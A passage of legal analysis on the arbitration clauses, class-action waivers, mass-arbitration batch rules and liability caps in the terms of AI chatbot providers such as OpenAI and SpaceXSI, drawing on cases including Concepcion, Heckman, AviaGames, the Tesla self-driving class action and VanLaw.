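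OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement*, which job applicants sign, lets the arbitrator decide most challenges, but only a court can decide whether the class waiver is valid. That protects the company, because an arbitrator who wrongly allowed a class action would be very hard to overrule. ChatGPT's terms go further and leave all disputes about enforceability to the San Francisco courts, so a user, unlike the plaintiff in *Rent-A-Center*, can bring her fairness arguments directly to a judge. The terms don't clearly say whether a judge also decides if a particular claim falls within the arbitration clause, so OpenAI could argue that the arbitrator decides that.

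### Flora v. Prisma Labs and later cases

*Flora v. Prisma Labs, Inc.* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, was an early test of an AI company's arbitration clause. Five users of Lensa, an app that turns users' photos into artistic portraits, proposed a class action accusing its developer of collecting their facial geometry in violation of an Illinois privacy statute. Lensa's terms barred class actions and required users to arbitrate in Santa Clara County and pay the filing fee. Users could opt out by writing to the company within 30 days.

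Judge Charles Breyer sent the case to arbitration. The users' only argument for procedural unfairness was that they couldn't negotiate the terms, and Breyer held that the opt-out defeated it. He reasoned that a new employee might be afraid to annoy an employer by opting out, but users of a photo app have no such worry. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds That Plaintiffs Must Arbitrate Their BIPA Claims* (2023) correctly reports that he rejected the unconscionability argument. He never considered whether the terms themselves were harsh, because he didn't need to once he had found no procedural unfairness.

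The users did win one point. Prisma argued that its terms implicitly let an arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement was valid, because they adopted the rules of the arbitration organization JAMS, which give arbitrators that power. Breyer doubted that ordinary users of a photo app would have understood this, and decided the challenge himself. Courts disagree on the issue, which could come up again with Character.AI, whose clause also names JAMS.

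*Flora* is a bad precedent for ChatGPT users. OpenAI also offers a 30-day opt-out, and its online form is easier to use than Lensa's written notice. If a user had missed the deadline, a judge who followed Breyer would rule against them without examining the fees or anything else in the clause. The user could cite a 2007 employment case in which California's Supreme Court found that an opt-out didn't remove all the pressure on workers, but would have difficulty claiming similar pressure. Grok's current terms have no opt-out, so *Flora* wouldn't help SpaceXSI.

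App companies don't always win. In *Gostev v. Skillz Platform, Inc.* (2023), the California Court of Appeal upheld a refusal to send a player's case against a mobile gaming platform to arbitration. The judges decided the question of fairness themselves rather than leaving it to the arbitrator, and agreed that the arbitration agreement was unconscionable.

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot company's arbitration clause is unconscionable. The Grok rulings of 2026 depended on whether users had agreed to the terms. OpenAI's clause has also come up in a proposed class action by ChatGPT subscribers over Microsoft's cloud computing deal with OpenAI. Microsoft argued that the subscribers were trying to avoid arbitration (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*).

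### OpenAI's severability clause

Most contracts have a *severability clause*, which keeps the remaining terms in force if a court strikes one of them. The one in OpenAI's dispute section does the same, unless striking part of the section would allow a class action, class arbitration or other representative action. In that case, the entire section becomes unenforceable.

| Term struck | Rest of the dispute section | Where the user can go |
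|---|---|---|
| A minor arbitration rule | Stands | Individual arbitration |
| The class waiver | Falls | Court, with a possible class action |
| The duty to arbitrate, but not the class waiver | Class waiver probably stands | Court, alone |

OpenAI presumably included the exception because it would rather face a class action in court, where it can appeal, than a class arbitration. The exception also weakens one of Scalia's arguments in *Concepcion*. If every company used such an exception, a state rule against class waivers would never force anyone into class arbitration. But the rule would still push disputes from arbitration into court, which Scalia also objected to.

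If the class waiver were unenforceable, the duty to arbitrate, the jury waiver and the 60-day negotiation period would no longer apply either. OpenAI's liability cap, disclaimer and choice of the San Francisco courts would remain, because they are in other parts of the terms. The 5,000 subscribers could then sue together, but OpenAI would argue that it owed each of them no more than $100 or a year's fees, though this cap might make little difference for a $150 loss.

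*Concepcion* makes it hard to strike down a class waiver while the duty to arbitrate is in force. A user has a better chance if she first defeats that duty, for instance by showing that the arbitration fees are prohibitive. This alone probably wouldn't let her bring a class action, since the waiver could still apply in court. She would have to challenge it separately under state law, but the FAA would no longer protect it because the dispute would not be going to arbitration.

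Someone who opts out in time starts from much the same position. If she persuades a California judge to strike the class waiver, the severability clause, read literally, makes the entire section unenforceable. She might then argue that users who never opted out don't have to arbitrate either. OpenAI would reply, probably correctly, that each user has a separate contract and that the judge ruled only on a waiver that applied in court. Her class would then be limited to other people who opted out, who may be few.

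### Grok's class waiver in court

The FAA covers agreements "to settle by arbitration", but Grok's terms send disputes to Texas courts first, and the class waiver applies there too. Scalia's reasoning in *Concepcion*, that class actions make arbitration slower and riskier, doesn't apply to a waiver used in court. The FAA therefore doesn't protect SpaceXSI while a case is in court. The company seems to have anticipated this, since its waiver applies only "where permitted by applicable law" and its ordinary severability clause keeps the other terms in force if the waiver fails.

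The waiver would be hard to enforce in California. *Concepcion* preempted the *Discover Bank* rule for arbitration agreements, but there is a good argument that the rule still applies to other contracts. An earlier case, *America Online v. Superior Court* (2001), is even closer to Grok's terms. A California appeals court refused to enforce a forum clause that required the state's consumers to sue in Virginia, partly because Virginia did not allow consumer class actions.

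Devin Rose's complaint about SuperGrok renewals would suit the *Discover Bank* rule. It concerns a few $30 charges, many other subscribers may have paid them, and he could try to show that the company planned this. A claim for a $40,000 hospital bill would fit poorly because the rule covers only small sums, although Scalia complained that the Ninth Circuit had once counted $4,000 as small.

Texas appears to have no equivalent rule. Its Supreme Court held in *In re Poly-America* (2008) that unconscionable contracts are unenforceable "whether relating to arbitration or not", so a Grok user could still argue that the waiver is unconscionable. But Texas courts are less inclined to accept that people need class actions. In *AutoNation v. Leroy* (2003), a Texas appeals court enforced a class waiver in an arbitration clause, but accepted that such a waiver might be fundamentally unfair in some circumstances.

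Federal judges in Texas might be no more receptive. In *LogistiCare v. NLRB* (2017), the Fifth Circuit upheld a class waiver for job applicants that was not part of an arbitration agreement, because it regards class actions as a procedure, not a substantive right. In *Killion v. KeHE Distributors* (2014), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and neighboring states, had refused to enforce a class waiver outside an arbitration agreement. Both were employment cases, so neither settles the matter for consumers.

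A Californian would therefore want to stay in California. But if she defeats the forum clause, she faces the fallback arbitration in Tarrant County, which has its own ban on class proceedings, and the FAA would protect that ban. Skaggs and Rose had a better strategy in arguing that they never agreed to the terms.

If she did agree to the terms, she would have to challenge the arbitration clause as well. She could object to the Texas hearing, the ban on injunctions, the rule that she pays her own costs even if she wins, and the one-year deadline for federal claims. Under *Ramirez*, a California judge could decide that so many defects justify rejecting the whole arbitration clause instead of removing only the defective terms. The judge could then assess the class waiver under state law, without applying the FAA.

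## What changes when millions use the product

A company with millions of users can make a lot of money from a small wrong to each one, and a class waiver often determines whether it has to give the money back. Suppose a chatbot company overcharges 5 million subscribers by $20 each, or $100 million in all. A class action could make it repay the whole sum. If the waiver holds and one subscriber in 10,000 brings an individual claim and wins, the company repays 500 people a total of $10,000 and keeps the other 99.99 percent.

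One in 10,000 may be too optimistic. NAM's *Consumer Fee Schedule* (2026) sets a filing fee of $225 for an ordinary consumer case. Unless state law makes the company pay, a ChatGPT subscriber who was overcharged $20, and noticed, would spend 11 times that amount to start arbitration. She could go to small claims court instead, but few people would give up a morning for $20.

For the woman with the $40,000 hospital bill, the same fee is a minor expense. Injury lawyers usually work for a share of what the client wins. If that share is a third, her lawyer would get about $13,000, which leaves little after the cost of a medical expert. A $3 million award for a death would bring the lawyer $1 million, so a lawyer will take that case without a class action.

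A class waiver therefore does little to stop claims over deaths and serious injuries. It mostly blocks claims over small sums, such as overbilling, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and plans that deliver less than advertised. It also blocks some modest injury claims, such as those of the 5,000 subscribers who each lost about $150 to the same wrong answer.

Privacy claims are less predictable because some statutes fix the damages. Frankfurt Kurnit mentioned $5,000 per violation in connection with the ChatGPT tracking suits. At that amount, a user could afford to arbitrate alone even if the disclosure cost her nothing.

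### Whether AI harm suits a class action

Users who defeat a class waiver still need a judge to certify the class. In federal court, the person suing must show that the class is too large for everyone to join the suit by name, that its members share questions of law or fact, that her claim is typical, and that she and her lawyers will represent the others properly. If she wants money for the class, she must also show that the shared questions *predominate* over individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives.

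Predominance is usually the hardest requirement. The judge asks whether the same evidence would prove each part of the plaintiff's case for everyone in the class. If the trial would turn into thousands of small trials about what each person saw, believed and suffered, the judge should refuse to certify the class.

Claims over chatbot harm would involve both shared and individual evidence. One model serves everyone, so if a company released it knowing that it was unreliable about drug interactions, the same internal records would prove that for every user. But the answers vary with the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and chance, and the company may replace the model several times a year. Users also respond differently to a bad answer. One might ignore it, another might check with a pharmacist, and a third might take the pill and feel fine.

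A shared design isn't enough by itself to certify a class. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit partly reversed the certification of classes in a suit over a steering defect in Ford trucks, because the trial judge had not adequately examined whether the owners could prove the defect with common evidence (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Partially Reverses Certification of Classes Challenging Ford Trucks*, 2026). Chatbot users would probably need systematic tests, not just a handful of screenshots, to show that the model gives the dangerous answer across many phrasings of the question.

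It is easier to bring a class action for a change to the product than for money. The people suing don't have to show predominance, only that the company treated the whole class the same way, so that one court order would help everyone. A class demanding a warning about drug interactions might therefore qualify even if a class seeking payment for hospital bills would not.

### The Tesla driver-assistance case

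The best available comparison is a suit over Tesla's driver-assistance software, an AI product that the company sells directly to its users. Both an arbitration clause and the rules for class certification have limited the suit.

Five Tesla owners sued the company in 2022, alleging that it had misled buyers about its cars' ability to drive themselves. In 2023 Judge Haywood Gilliam ordered four of them to arbitrate because they had accepted an arbitration clause when buying their cars on Tesla's website, according to InsideEVs' *Judge Orders Tesla Owners Towards Arbitration*. The clause didn't bind the fifth owner, but Gilliam dismissed that owner's claims as filed too late, though he allowed an amended complaint. Reuters' *Tesla scores Autopilot victory as judge rules owners must use arbitration* (2023) said the result spared Tesla from class claims on behalf of much larger groups.

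The case continued with Thomas LoSavio as lead plaintiff. He had paid $8,000 for two software packages in 2017. On 18 August 2025, Judge Rita Lin certified two classes of Californians who had paid for the "Full Self-Driving" package. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), shows how much the arbitration clause had narrowed the case. One class covered people who bought the package before 19 May 2017, when the arbitration period began. The other covered people who bought it in the following seven years and had opted out of arbitration. Everyone else who bought it in those seven years was excluded, presumably most buyers, since few people opt out.

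Lin then had to decide whether the remaining buyers had seen the same statements. From October 2016 to August 2024, Tesla stated on the "Autopilot" page of its website that its cars already had the hardware needed for full self-driving. LoSavio relied on that statement and on Elon Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. Lin rejected the prediction as a basis for a class because Musk had made it only four times, three of them on Twitter, and LoSavio had no evidence that buyers in general saw it.

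Nobody could prove that each buyer had read the Autopilot page either, but Lin was willing to infer it. Tesla doesn't run conventional advertising or use independent dealers, and that page was its main written description of the software, so Lin reasoned that people spending thousands of dollars would probably read it. Tesla countered that only about 14,000 of the more than 11 million people who visited its website in December 2019 opened the page. Lin thought these figures were weak evidence about buyers, since most visitors weren't there to buy the software.

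Business groups disputed the inference. In a brief filed with its *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that a customer could have ordered the package at a Tesla sales center without opening the page, and that a statement cannot harm someone who never saw it.

The Ninth Circuit agreed to hear Tesla's appeal, and the trial judge paused the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *Tesla 'Self-Driving' Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal*, 2026). On 16 October the appeals court threw out the order certifying the class (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026) because it found no proof that all class members had seen the same statement about hardware (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The drivers have asked the full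 Ninth Circuit to take up the case and clarify the standard (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*). The court does not seem to have answered yet.

The reported reason for the reversal concerns advertising, not the technology. Tesla had also argued that each generation of sensors and computers in its cars would need separate proof. Lin disagreed because LoSavio's expert had testified that all of them struggled in bad weather. Chatbot users could make a similar argument about a flaw that persists across versions of a model, but they would be citing a trial judge's reasoning from an order that has been reversed.

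Applied to complaints about chatbots, the Tesla case suggests something like this:

| Complaint | Evidence common to all users | What may differ | Fit with a class action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGrok renewals | Sign-up and cancellation screens | Whether each subscriber wanted to continue | Good |
| ChatGPT queries passed to Meta and Google | The tracking code | What each user typed, and what notice each had | Fairly good |
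| Claude Max usage multiples | Sales pages and weekly limits | Which pages each buyer saw | Fairly good, if everyone had to pass the same page |
| Wrong answer about a drug | Design and testing records | The question, the answer, reliance and medical history | Poor |

The third row matters to Kahn and Smith, who are suing Anthropic over the Claude Max limits. Anthropic put its "5x or 20x" multiples on its main sales pages, which helps their case. They may still have to show that subscribers couldn't buy the plan without seeing the multiples, and Anthropic could argue that some people followed the links to the explanation.

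Striking down class waivers would thus help users more with claims about billing, advertising and privacy than with claims about dangerous answers. Courts can also handle many individual injury suits together before trial without certifying a class. OpenAI has tried to limit that too, by writing its waiver to cover "consolidated" proceedings as well as class actions.

### Deterrence against cost

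The debate over whether class actions are worthwhile is older than AI, and the invented overcharge shows how the two sides focus on different results. Suppose the 5 million subscribers bring a class action and settle for $30 million, and their lawyers take a quarter. The lawyers get $7.5 million and each subscriber gets $4.50. Critics object to the large fee and trivial payment, while supporters argue that the company has paid $30 million instead of $10,000 and will be more careful next time.

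The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a critic of class actions, argues that broad classes include people who lost nothing and that consumers end up bearing the cost of paying them. A defense-side review in the National Law Review argues that a lawyer needs only one plaintiff to threaten a company with massive liability, without anyone examining the individual claims.

On the other side, Justice Breyer pointed out in *Concepcion* that few people will sue alone over a small sum. The same can be true of larger sums. Lin found that Tesla buyers who had spent thousands of dollars on software had no significant interest in suing individually, because litigation would cost much more, and Tesla did not dispute this. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that absent class members' claims would be hard to pursue alone, but still refused to revive a damages class in a privacy suit over Google's Incognito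 browsing mode, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026).

The Chamber's objection about uninjured people has some force in a false-advertising case like Tesla's but very little in an overcharge case, where the company's billing records show who was overcharged and by how much. Deterrence is a better argument than compensation for class actions over AI products, because no one will miss $4.50, but a company that expects to keep $99,990,000 has a strong incentive to repeat the overcharge. State attorneys general can also sue, but they can't pursue every company that shortchanges its customers.

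### Mass arbitration

Companies that use class waivers assume that customers won't file claims individually. In a *mass arbitration*, a law firm signs up thousands of customers with similar complaints and files a separate claim for each, so the company faces thousands of the individual arbitrations its terms require.

Arbitration organizations charge the business a fee for each consumer claim, and much of the money is due before anyone has looked at the merits. Mondaq's *The Evolution of Mass Arbitration* calculates that 1,000 claims under the American Arbitration Association's ordinary consumer rules would cost a business $375,000 or $500,000 in filing fees alone. If each claim was for $20, the business would pay up to $500,000 to dispute $20,000, so it might well settle even if it expected to win.

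Tesla owners had this option after their first attempt at a class action failed. Their lawyer, Andrew Kirtley, said he was prepared to file thousands of arbitration cases, according to InsideEVs.

Business groups regard mass arbitration as extortion. *Private Power Public Harm* (2025), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, has a chapter on meritless claims and possible breaches of legal ethics. The complaint is fair when a law firm files claims without checking that its clients used the product. But a company has little ground to object to customers filing separate claims if its own contract requires them to arbitrate separately.

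In the best-known example, about 75,000 people filed claims alleging that Amazon's Echo devices had recorded them without consent through Alexa, its voice assistant. At $375 each, the filing fees would have been about $28 million, consistent with the estimate of potentially tens of millions in Deccan Herald's *Amazon ends use of arbitration for customer disputes*. ABA Journal's *Amazon drops arbitration requirement after facing over 75,000 demands* reported that Amazon dropped arbitration on 3 May 2021 and directed customer disputes to the courts of King County, Washington. Amazon then faced class actions, including one about the children's version of the Echo Dot.

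Amazon's US customers must arbitrate disputes again from 14 August 2026, five years after the company dropped the requirement. Cases already under way can continue. A spokesperson called arbitration "a fast, cost-effective way to resolve disputes" (Insurance Journal's *Amazon Reinstates Binding Arbitration, Bars Class-Action Lawsuits* (2026)).

The new terms, which also cover Alexa, contain a defense against what happened in 2021. If coordinated lawyers file 25 or more similar claims within six months, JAMS, the arbitration organization, groups them into batches. PPC Land reports that each batch initially has at least 25 claims, rising to at least 100 once the total exceeds 500 and at least 500 once it exceeds 2,500. Each batch has one arbitrator and one set of administrative fees, so if the 75,000 Echo claims were filed today, Amazon could owe 150 sets of fees. Both sides must also disclose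 any outside investors funding the claims, and customers can't opt out.

A company can also defend itself by dropping the clause after claims arrive, though this is risky. Major League Baseball's digital company removed arbitration from its terms in 2024. When 5,628 customers with video-privacy claims tried to make it arbitrate, Judge Analisa Torres refused in March 2026 because they hadn't shown that the 2020 clause was still in force, according to Bloomberg Law's *MLB Beats Mass-Arbitration Effort by Video-Privacy Claimants* (2026). She allowed limited evidence-gathering on that question, so the customers may still succeed. A company that avoids arbitration this way also provides evidence for the argument in *Harris* that its promise to arbitrate was illusory.

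### OpenAI's batches and NAM's fees

OpenAI's batch rule applies when the same or similar lawyers file at least 25 substantially similar claims within 90 days of each other. NAM then groups the claims into batches of up to 50. Each batch is one proceeding, with one arbitrator, one set of fees and one hearing, so 10,000 claims would become 200 proceedings.

Under NAM's fees, which took effect on 1 July 2026, the business pays $2,280 in fixed fees plus $650 for each hour of the arbitrator's time in an ordinary case with a hearing. NAM charges less for mass filings, which it defines as 25 or more similar claims with coordinated lawyers. The business pays $300 for each of the first 1,000 claims and $275 for each one after that, and the claimant pays $100. If a claim goes further, the business pays $525 when NAM starts setting up the panel and another $525 before the hearing.

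NAM's schedule doesn't define a "set" of fees for a batch. If NAM charged each batch as it would charge one claim in a mass filing, 10,000 claims would cost the following, before the arbitrators' time at $630 an hour:

| | Fees on every claim | One set of fees per batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of fees | 10,000 | 200 |
| OpenAI, at filing | $2,775,000 | $60,000 |
| OpenAI, if every claim reaches a hearing | A further $10,500,000 | A further $210,000 |
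| Claimants, at filing | $1,000,000 ($100 each) | $20,000 ($2 each) |

On these figures, the batch rule cuts OpenAI's fixed fees by about 98 percent. If the claims were for $20 each, or $200,000 altogether, those fees would fall from 66 times the amount in dispute to slightly more than that amount. OpenAI would have far less reason to settle bad claims and less reason to settle good ones. Claimants would save money too, which makes the rule easier to defend as fair.

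OpenAI may not get all of these savings. When a contract departs from the fee schedule, NAM's administrator decides which fees apply and could set a higher fee for a batch of 50 claims than for a single claim.

NAM's own system also protects companies. Either side can request a procedural arbitrator, who checks whether lawyers filed the claims properly. The business then owes the full initial fee only on claims that pass, and half the fee on claims that the parties settle or withdraw before the decision. This removes much of the incentive to file thousands of claims without checking them.

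The American Arbitration Association has similarly begun charging a flat fee to start a mass arbitration, however many claims there are. The business pays $8,125 of it and the claimants pay $3,125, according to Business Law Today's *The Evolution of Mass Arbitration*. Fees for each case come later, including a final fee of $600 per case that the business pays under the association's *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026).

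Lawyers could try to avoid OpenAI's batches by spacing claims more than 90 days apart or by splitting them among unconnected firms, but neither option is attractive. A firm that files 24 claims every three months would need more than 100 years to file 10,000.

Batching doesn't replace a class action either, because it covers only people who found a lawyer and filed, while a class action covers everyone who doesn't opt out, including people who never noticed the overcharge. If all 5 million overcharged subscribers filed, their claims would fill 100,000 batches.

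### Heckman and AviaGames

Courts have refused to enforce two companies' rules for mass claims, including Ticketmaster's. Its terms sent customers' disputes to New Era ADR, a new arbitration company that, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, described its mission as protecting clients from "mass arbitration risk". Ticket buyers brought a proposed class action accusing Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, of anticompetitive practices, and the companies asked for arbitration.

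In *Heckman v. Live Nation*, decided on 28 October 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that both the delegation clause and the arbitration agreement as a whole were unconscionable under California law (Goodwin's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Mass Arbitration Agreement as Unenforceable under California Law* (2024)). Under the rules of New Era, the arbitration provider, decisions in a few test cases governed similar claims by other people, who had no chance to be heard in those cases. The court also called the rules "borderline unintelligible". It held separately that the FAA did not cover the procedure because it was "not arbitration as envisioned by the FAA" (Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2024)). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025 (Bleemer's *Scotus's New Term Won't Include New Arbitration Cases. But Wait* (2025)).

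Lawyers for companies read the decision narrowly. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024) argues that the ruling depends on features unique to New Era. The AviaGames case weakens that argument, because the company used the long-established American Arbitration Association and still lost.

Players say AviaGames matched them against bots while promising human opponents. The company's batching rule applied to 25 or more similar claims. Each side picked ten cases to go first, normally with a different arbitrator for each. If the parties couldn't then settle the rest, another 20 followed, and so on. The rulings, reprinted in the *Appendix* to the company's Supreme Court petition, criticize the delay this would cause. One law firm alone had more than 4,100 clients with such claims, which would take over 200 rounds. Judge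 Edward Chen had found in an earlier case that a similar queue might leave some customers waiting 150 years.

Chen reasoned that a player who expected such a wait might never file. The delay would also affect only players, since AviaGames would never bring 25 similar claims against one of them. Because of the delegation clause, players had to wait even for a decision on whether the arbitration agreement was valid.

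The Ninth Circuit upheld his ruling. It held that the batching rule was unconscionable on its own, and objected to a deadline for filing claims that applied to players but not to the company. It also upheld Chen's refusal to delete the bad terms and enforce the rest, reasoning that AviaGames should not benefit from rules that discouraged people from filing. The U.S. Supreme Court scheduled the company's petition, No. 25-1008, for its conference of 14 May 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court's *Aviagames, Inc., Petitioner v. Andrew Pandolfi, et al* (2026)). It then declined to take the case, according to *SCOTUS Denies AviaGames Certiorari on Arbitration Issues*, a statement by the players' lawyers, Burns Charest. The suit has returned to the trial court as a proposed class action.

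### Would OpenAI's batch rule survive?

| | Ticketmaster | AviaGames | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the clause is enforceable | Arbitrator | Arbitrator | San Francisco courts |
| Order of claims | Test cases first | 20 at a time | No fixed order |
| Effect on other people's claims | Test cases govern similar claims | Others wait | None stated |
| Hearing | Under New Era's expedited rules | Usually one arbitrator per claim | One hearing for up to 50 people |
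| Result | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | No ruling known |

OpenAI's rule avoids the worst defects of both. All 200 batches could go ahead at once, whereas AviaGames' rule would have put the same 10,000 claims through 500 rounds. But OpenAI's terms set no timetable, and NAM would have to find enough arbitrators who are retired judges or California lawyers. The terms don't make the result of one batch binding on another, so no user loses because of a hearing she took no part in. A court decides whether the clause is enforceable, so users don't have to wait in a queue for that decision.

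OpenAI's clause shares some of the lesser defects. The batch rule is one-sided in practice because OpenAI won't file 25 similar claims against its users through the same lawyers. The terms also adopt NAM's rules by linking to them, and in both cases the Ninth Circuit faulted the company for relying on an outside organization's rules, which could change. These defects probably wouldn't be enough to make the clause unenforceable. Chen stressed that he was not condemning every way of managing mass claims, and the Institute for Legal Reform lists cases in which courts have upheld batching.

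OpenAI's single hearing creates a problem that AviaGames' rule did not. If 50 people share a seven-hour day, each gets about eight minutes. That is plenty of time for identical $20 overcharges, but much too little for someone who has to show what she asked the chatbot, why she believed the answer and how it injured her. She would also lose the chance of an in-person hearing in her own county, which OpenAI's terms otherwise allow. OpenAI could reply that such different claims aren't "substantially similar", so the rule wouldn't apply to them. But the terms don't specify who decides that, and if NAM does, an injured user could end up in a batch against her will.

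A user might also cite the second holding in *Heckman* and argue that a joint hearing for 50 strangers isn't arbitration under the FAA. If a court agreed, the class waiver could lose the federal protection it has had since *Concepcion*. The argument seems a stretch, because each of the 50 would be a party to the hearing, unlike Ticketmaster's customers. It is still awkward for OpenAI to answer, because its class waiver prohibits consolidated proceedings while its batch rule, a paragraph later, requires "a single consolidated arbitration".

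If a court struck down the batch rule, OpenAI's terms would send the affected claims to individual arbitration. The company would lose the 98 percent saving and face NAM's fees on every claim. Lawyers with thousands of clients might prefer that to a class action, so they might challenge only the batch rule. Lawyers who want a class action would ask the judge to throw out the whole arbitration clause, as Chen did.

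## Disclaimers and liability caps for harmful output

Arbitration clauses and class waivers control where and how an injured user brings her claim, while disclaimers and liability caps control how much the company owes if she wins. A court can reject one kind of term and enforce the other. A user who defeats an arbitration clause might therefore get a jury trial, but the judge may still have to limit her award to $100 or a year's fees. If the court instead enforces the arbitration clause and rejects the cap, she would have to arbitrate, but with no limit on her award.

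Three kinds of terms deal with money, and people often confuse them. Suppose the woman who took a painkiller on a chatbot's advice has complications that double her hospital bill to $80,000, and that she had paid OpenAI $20 a month for a year before the bad answer.

| Term | OpenAI's version | Effect on her claim, if valid |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer of warranties | No promise that ChatGPT is accurate, free of errors or fit for any purpose | She can't sue over a broken promise, but can still sue for negligence |
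| Exclusion of kinds of damage | No payment for "indirect", "consequential" and similar losses | OpenAI could argue that it owes nothing for the medical bills |
| Liability cap | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | At most $240 for all her losses together |

The cap would leave her with at most 0.3 percent of her bill, and the exclusion also applies. US sales law treats an injury from a defective purchase as a consequential loss. If a judge did the same here, she could recover only direct losses, such as the fee she paid for a faulty service. In a negligence case, though, medical bills are a very common kind of loss, and it would be hard to justify calling them "indirect."

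### Does "liability under these Terms" include injuries?

OpenAI's cap covers only liability "under these Terms", but its arbitration clause applies to claims "arising out of or relating to these Terms or our Services". A judge could conclude that OpenAI knew how to cover every claim about ChatGPT and chose narrower words for the cap.

Character.AI's terms leave less room for argument, as do those of Anthropic and SpaceXSI, which name negligence in their caps. According to ConductAtlas, Character.AI's cap covers "all damages, losses or causes of action", and its exclusion of indirect losses names negligence and strict liability.

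The woman would argue that OpenAI's duty not to injure her carelessly comes from the general law, not from the terms. A California statute supports her: "Every person is bound, without contract, to abstain from injuring" others. California courts also read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, and expect a company to state plainly that it is excluding liability for its own negligence.

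OpenAI would reply that the cap's formula refers to the service "that gave rise to the claim", and that this could be a claim of any type. It could also rely on the exclusion of indirect losses, which doesn't contain the words "under these Terms". Her reading of the cap seems better, but OpenAI could defeat it by adding the word "negligence" in its next update. She would then have to show that the law forbids the cap.

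### Willful injury and gross negligence

California forbids some liability caps. Section 1668 of its Civil Code, which dates from the 19th century, bars contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for fraud, willful injury or a violation of law. Until 2025 it was unclear whether the statute also barred contracts that only limited what a company paid for such wrongs.

The California Supreme Court settled this question in a dispute between a barbecue sauce company and its manufacturer. New England Country Foods had sold its sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's since 1999 and later hired VanLaw to make it. Their contract excluded lost profits and capped each side's liability at two years' gross revenue from the product. New England sued for $6 million, alleging that VanLaw ended its relationship with Trader Joe's by secretly offering to copy the sauce and sell it to the chain directly.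 A federal judge dismissed the case, reasoning that the contract only limited damages, and the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court whether that was right.

In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (2025), Justice Goodwin Liu wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that section 1668 of the Civil Code invalidates caps on damages for willful injury, just as it invalidates full releases. He reasoned that a cap lets a company escape some of its responsibility by paying less than another wrongdoer would have to. If caps were allowed, he wrote, companies could "put a price on violating our social policy" against deliberate harm.

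VanLaw asked for a case-by-case approach because both sides were businesses that had negotiated the contract, but Liu rejected it. A chatbot user who proves willful injury therefore doesn't have to show that the terms were unfair or that she had no power to negotiate them.

One of the precedents Liu discussed is closer to a subscription. A seed company limited its liability to the price of the seed, but it had knowingly sold tomato growers a mixture that included late-ripening plants, and the growers lost half a field. The court considered such a limit void. A chatbot company's liability cap would probably also be void, whatever the amount, if the company knowingly misrepresented its product's safety.

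Willfulness would be harder to prove. Nobody at OpenAI would have wanted the woman to bleed, and Liu gave little guidance on what counts as willful, because he assumed without deciding that VanLaw had acted willfully. He also said that section 1668 doesn't apply to a mere breach of contract, even a deliberate one.

*Gross negligence*, an extreme failure to take care, is a more realistic accusation. In a 2007 case against the city of Santa Barbara, California's Supreme Court held that a contract generally cannot excuse a company from "even a minimal standard of care". Suppose OpenAI's own tests had shown that ChatGPT got one in five questions about blood thinners wrong, and the company released it anyway without a warning or a fix. A jury might call that gross negligence, and the cap would then be unenforceable. SpaceXSI's cap already makes an exception for gross negligence, so the company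 gives up little protection that a California court would have enforced.

Section 1668 also covers violations of law, including negligent ones. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, the same court ruled a week after *VanLaw*, in a cyclist's case against Oakland, that such violations include breaches of specific statutory duties but not of the judge-made duty to take reasonable care. New statutes on AI could therefore weaken caps without mentioning them. For example, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If a company ignored that duty and a user was harmed, its cap might well be void. However, one justice in the Oakland case cautioned that not every claim with some basis in a statute defeats a release.

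### Ordinary negligence: the Tunkl factors

Most claims over bad answers would allege ordinary negligence, for which California has a more flexible rule. Before a University of California hospital would admit Hugo Tunkl, he had to sign a release excusing it from liability for its staff's negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's Supreme Court held the release invalid because it affected the public interest, and listed six features of such contracts, not all of which need to be present.

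| Feature | The hospital | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | Yes | Probably, since lawmakers have begun to regulate chatbots |
| The service is important, and some people need it | Yes | Disputed |
| The company offers it to the public | Yes | Yes |
| The company has much more bargaining power | Yes | Yes |
| The contract is standard, with no option to pay more for full protection | Yes | Yes |
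| The customer is under the company's control | Yes | Mostly no |

OpenAI would focus on the second and last rows. California courts have repeatedly upheld releases for gyms and recreational sports because people don't need them the way a patient needs a hospital. A chatbot user also decides for herself whether to swallow the pill. She could answer that many people ask chatbots health questions because they can't easily see a doctor. That argument would be stronger if the company advertised its product for health questions than if it prominently told users to ask a pharmacist.

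*Tunkl* concerned a complete release, but California courts have applied its factors to limits on damages too. In a 2012 case that Liu described, an appeals court upheld such a limit against a negligence claim over a study of food-disinfection equipment. That case involved money and a contract between businesses, so it offers little guidance on bodily injury. The woman's case could go either way, so it matters whether she can use a different body of law.

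### Consumer goods and defective products

Two rules that treat bodily injury separately would help her more than *Tunkl*, but they apply to things people buy, not to services.

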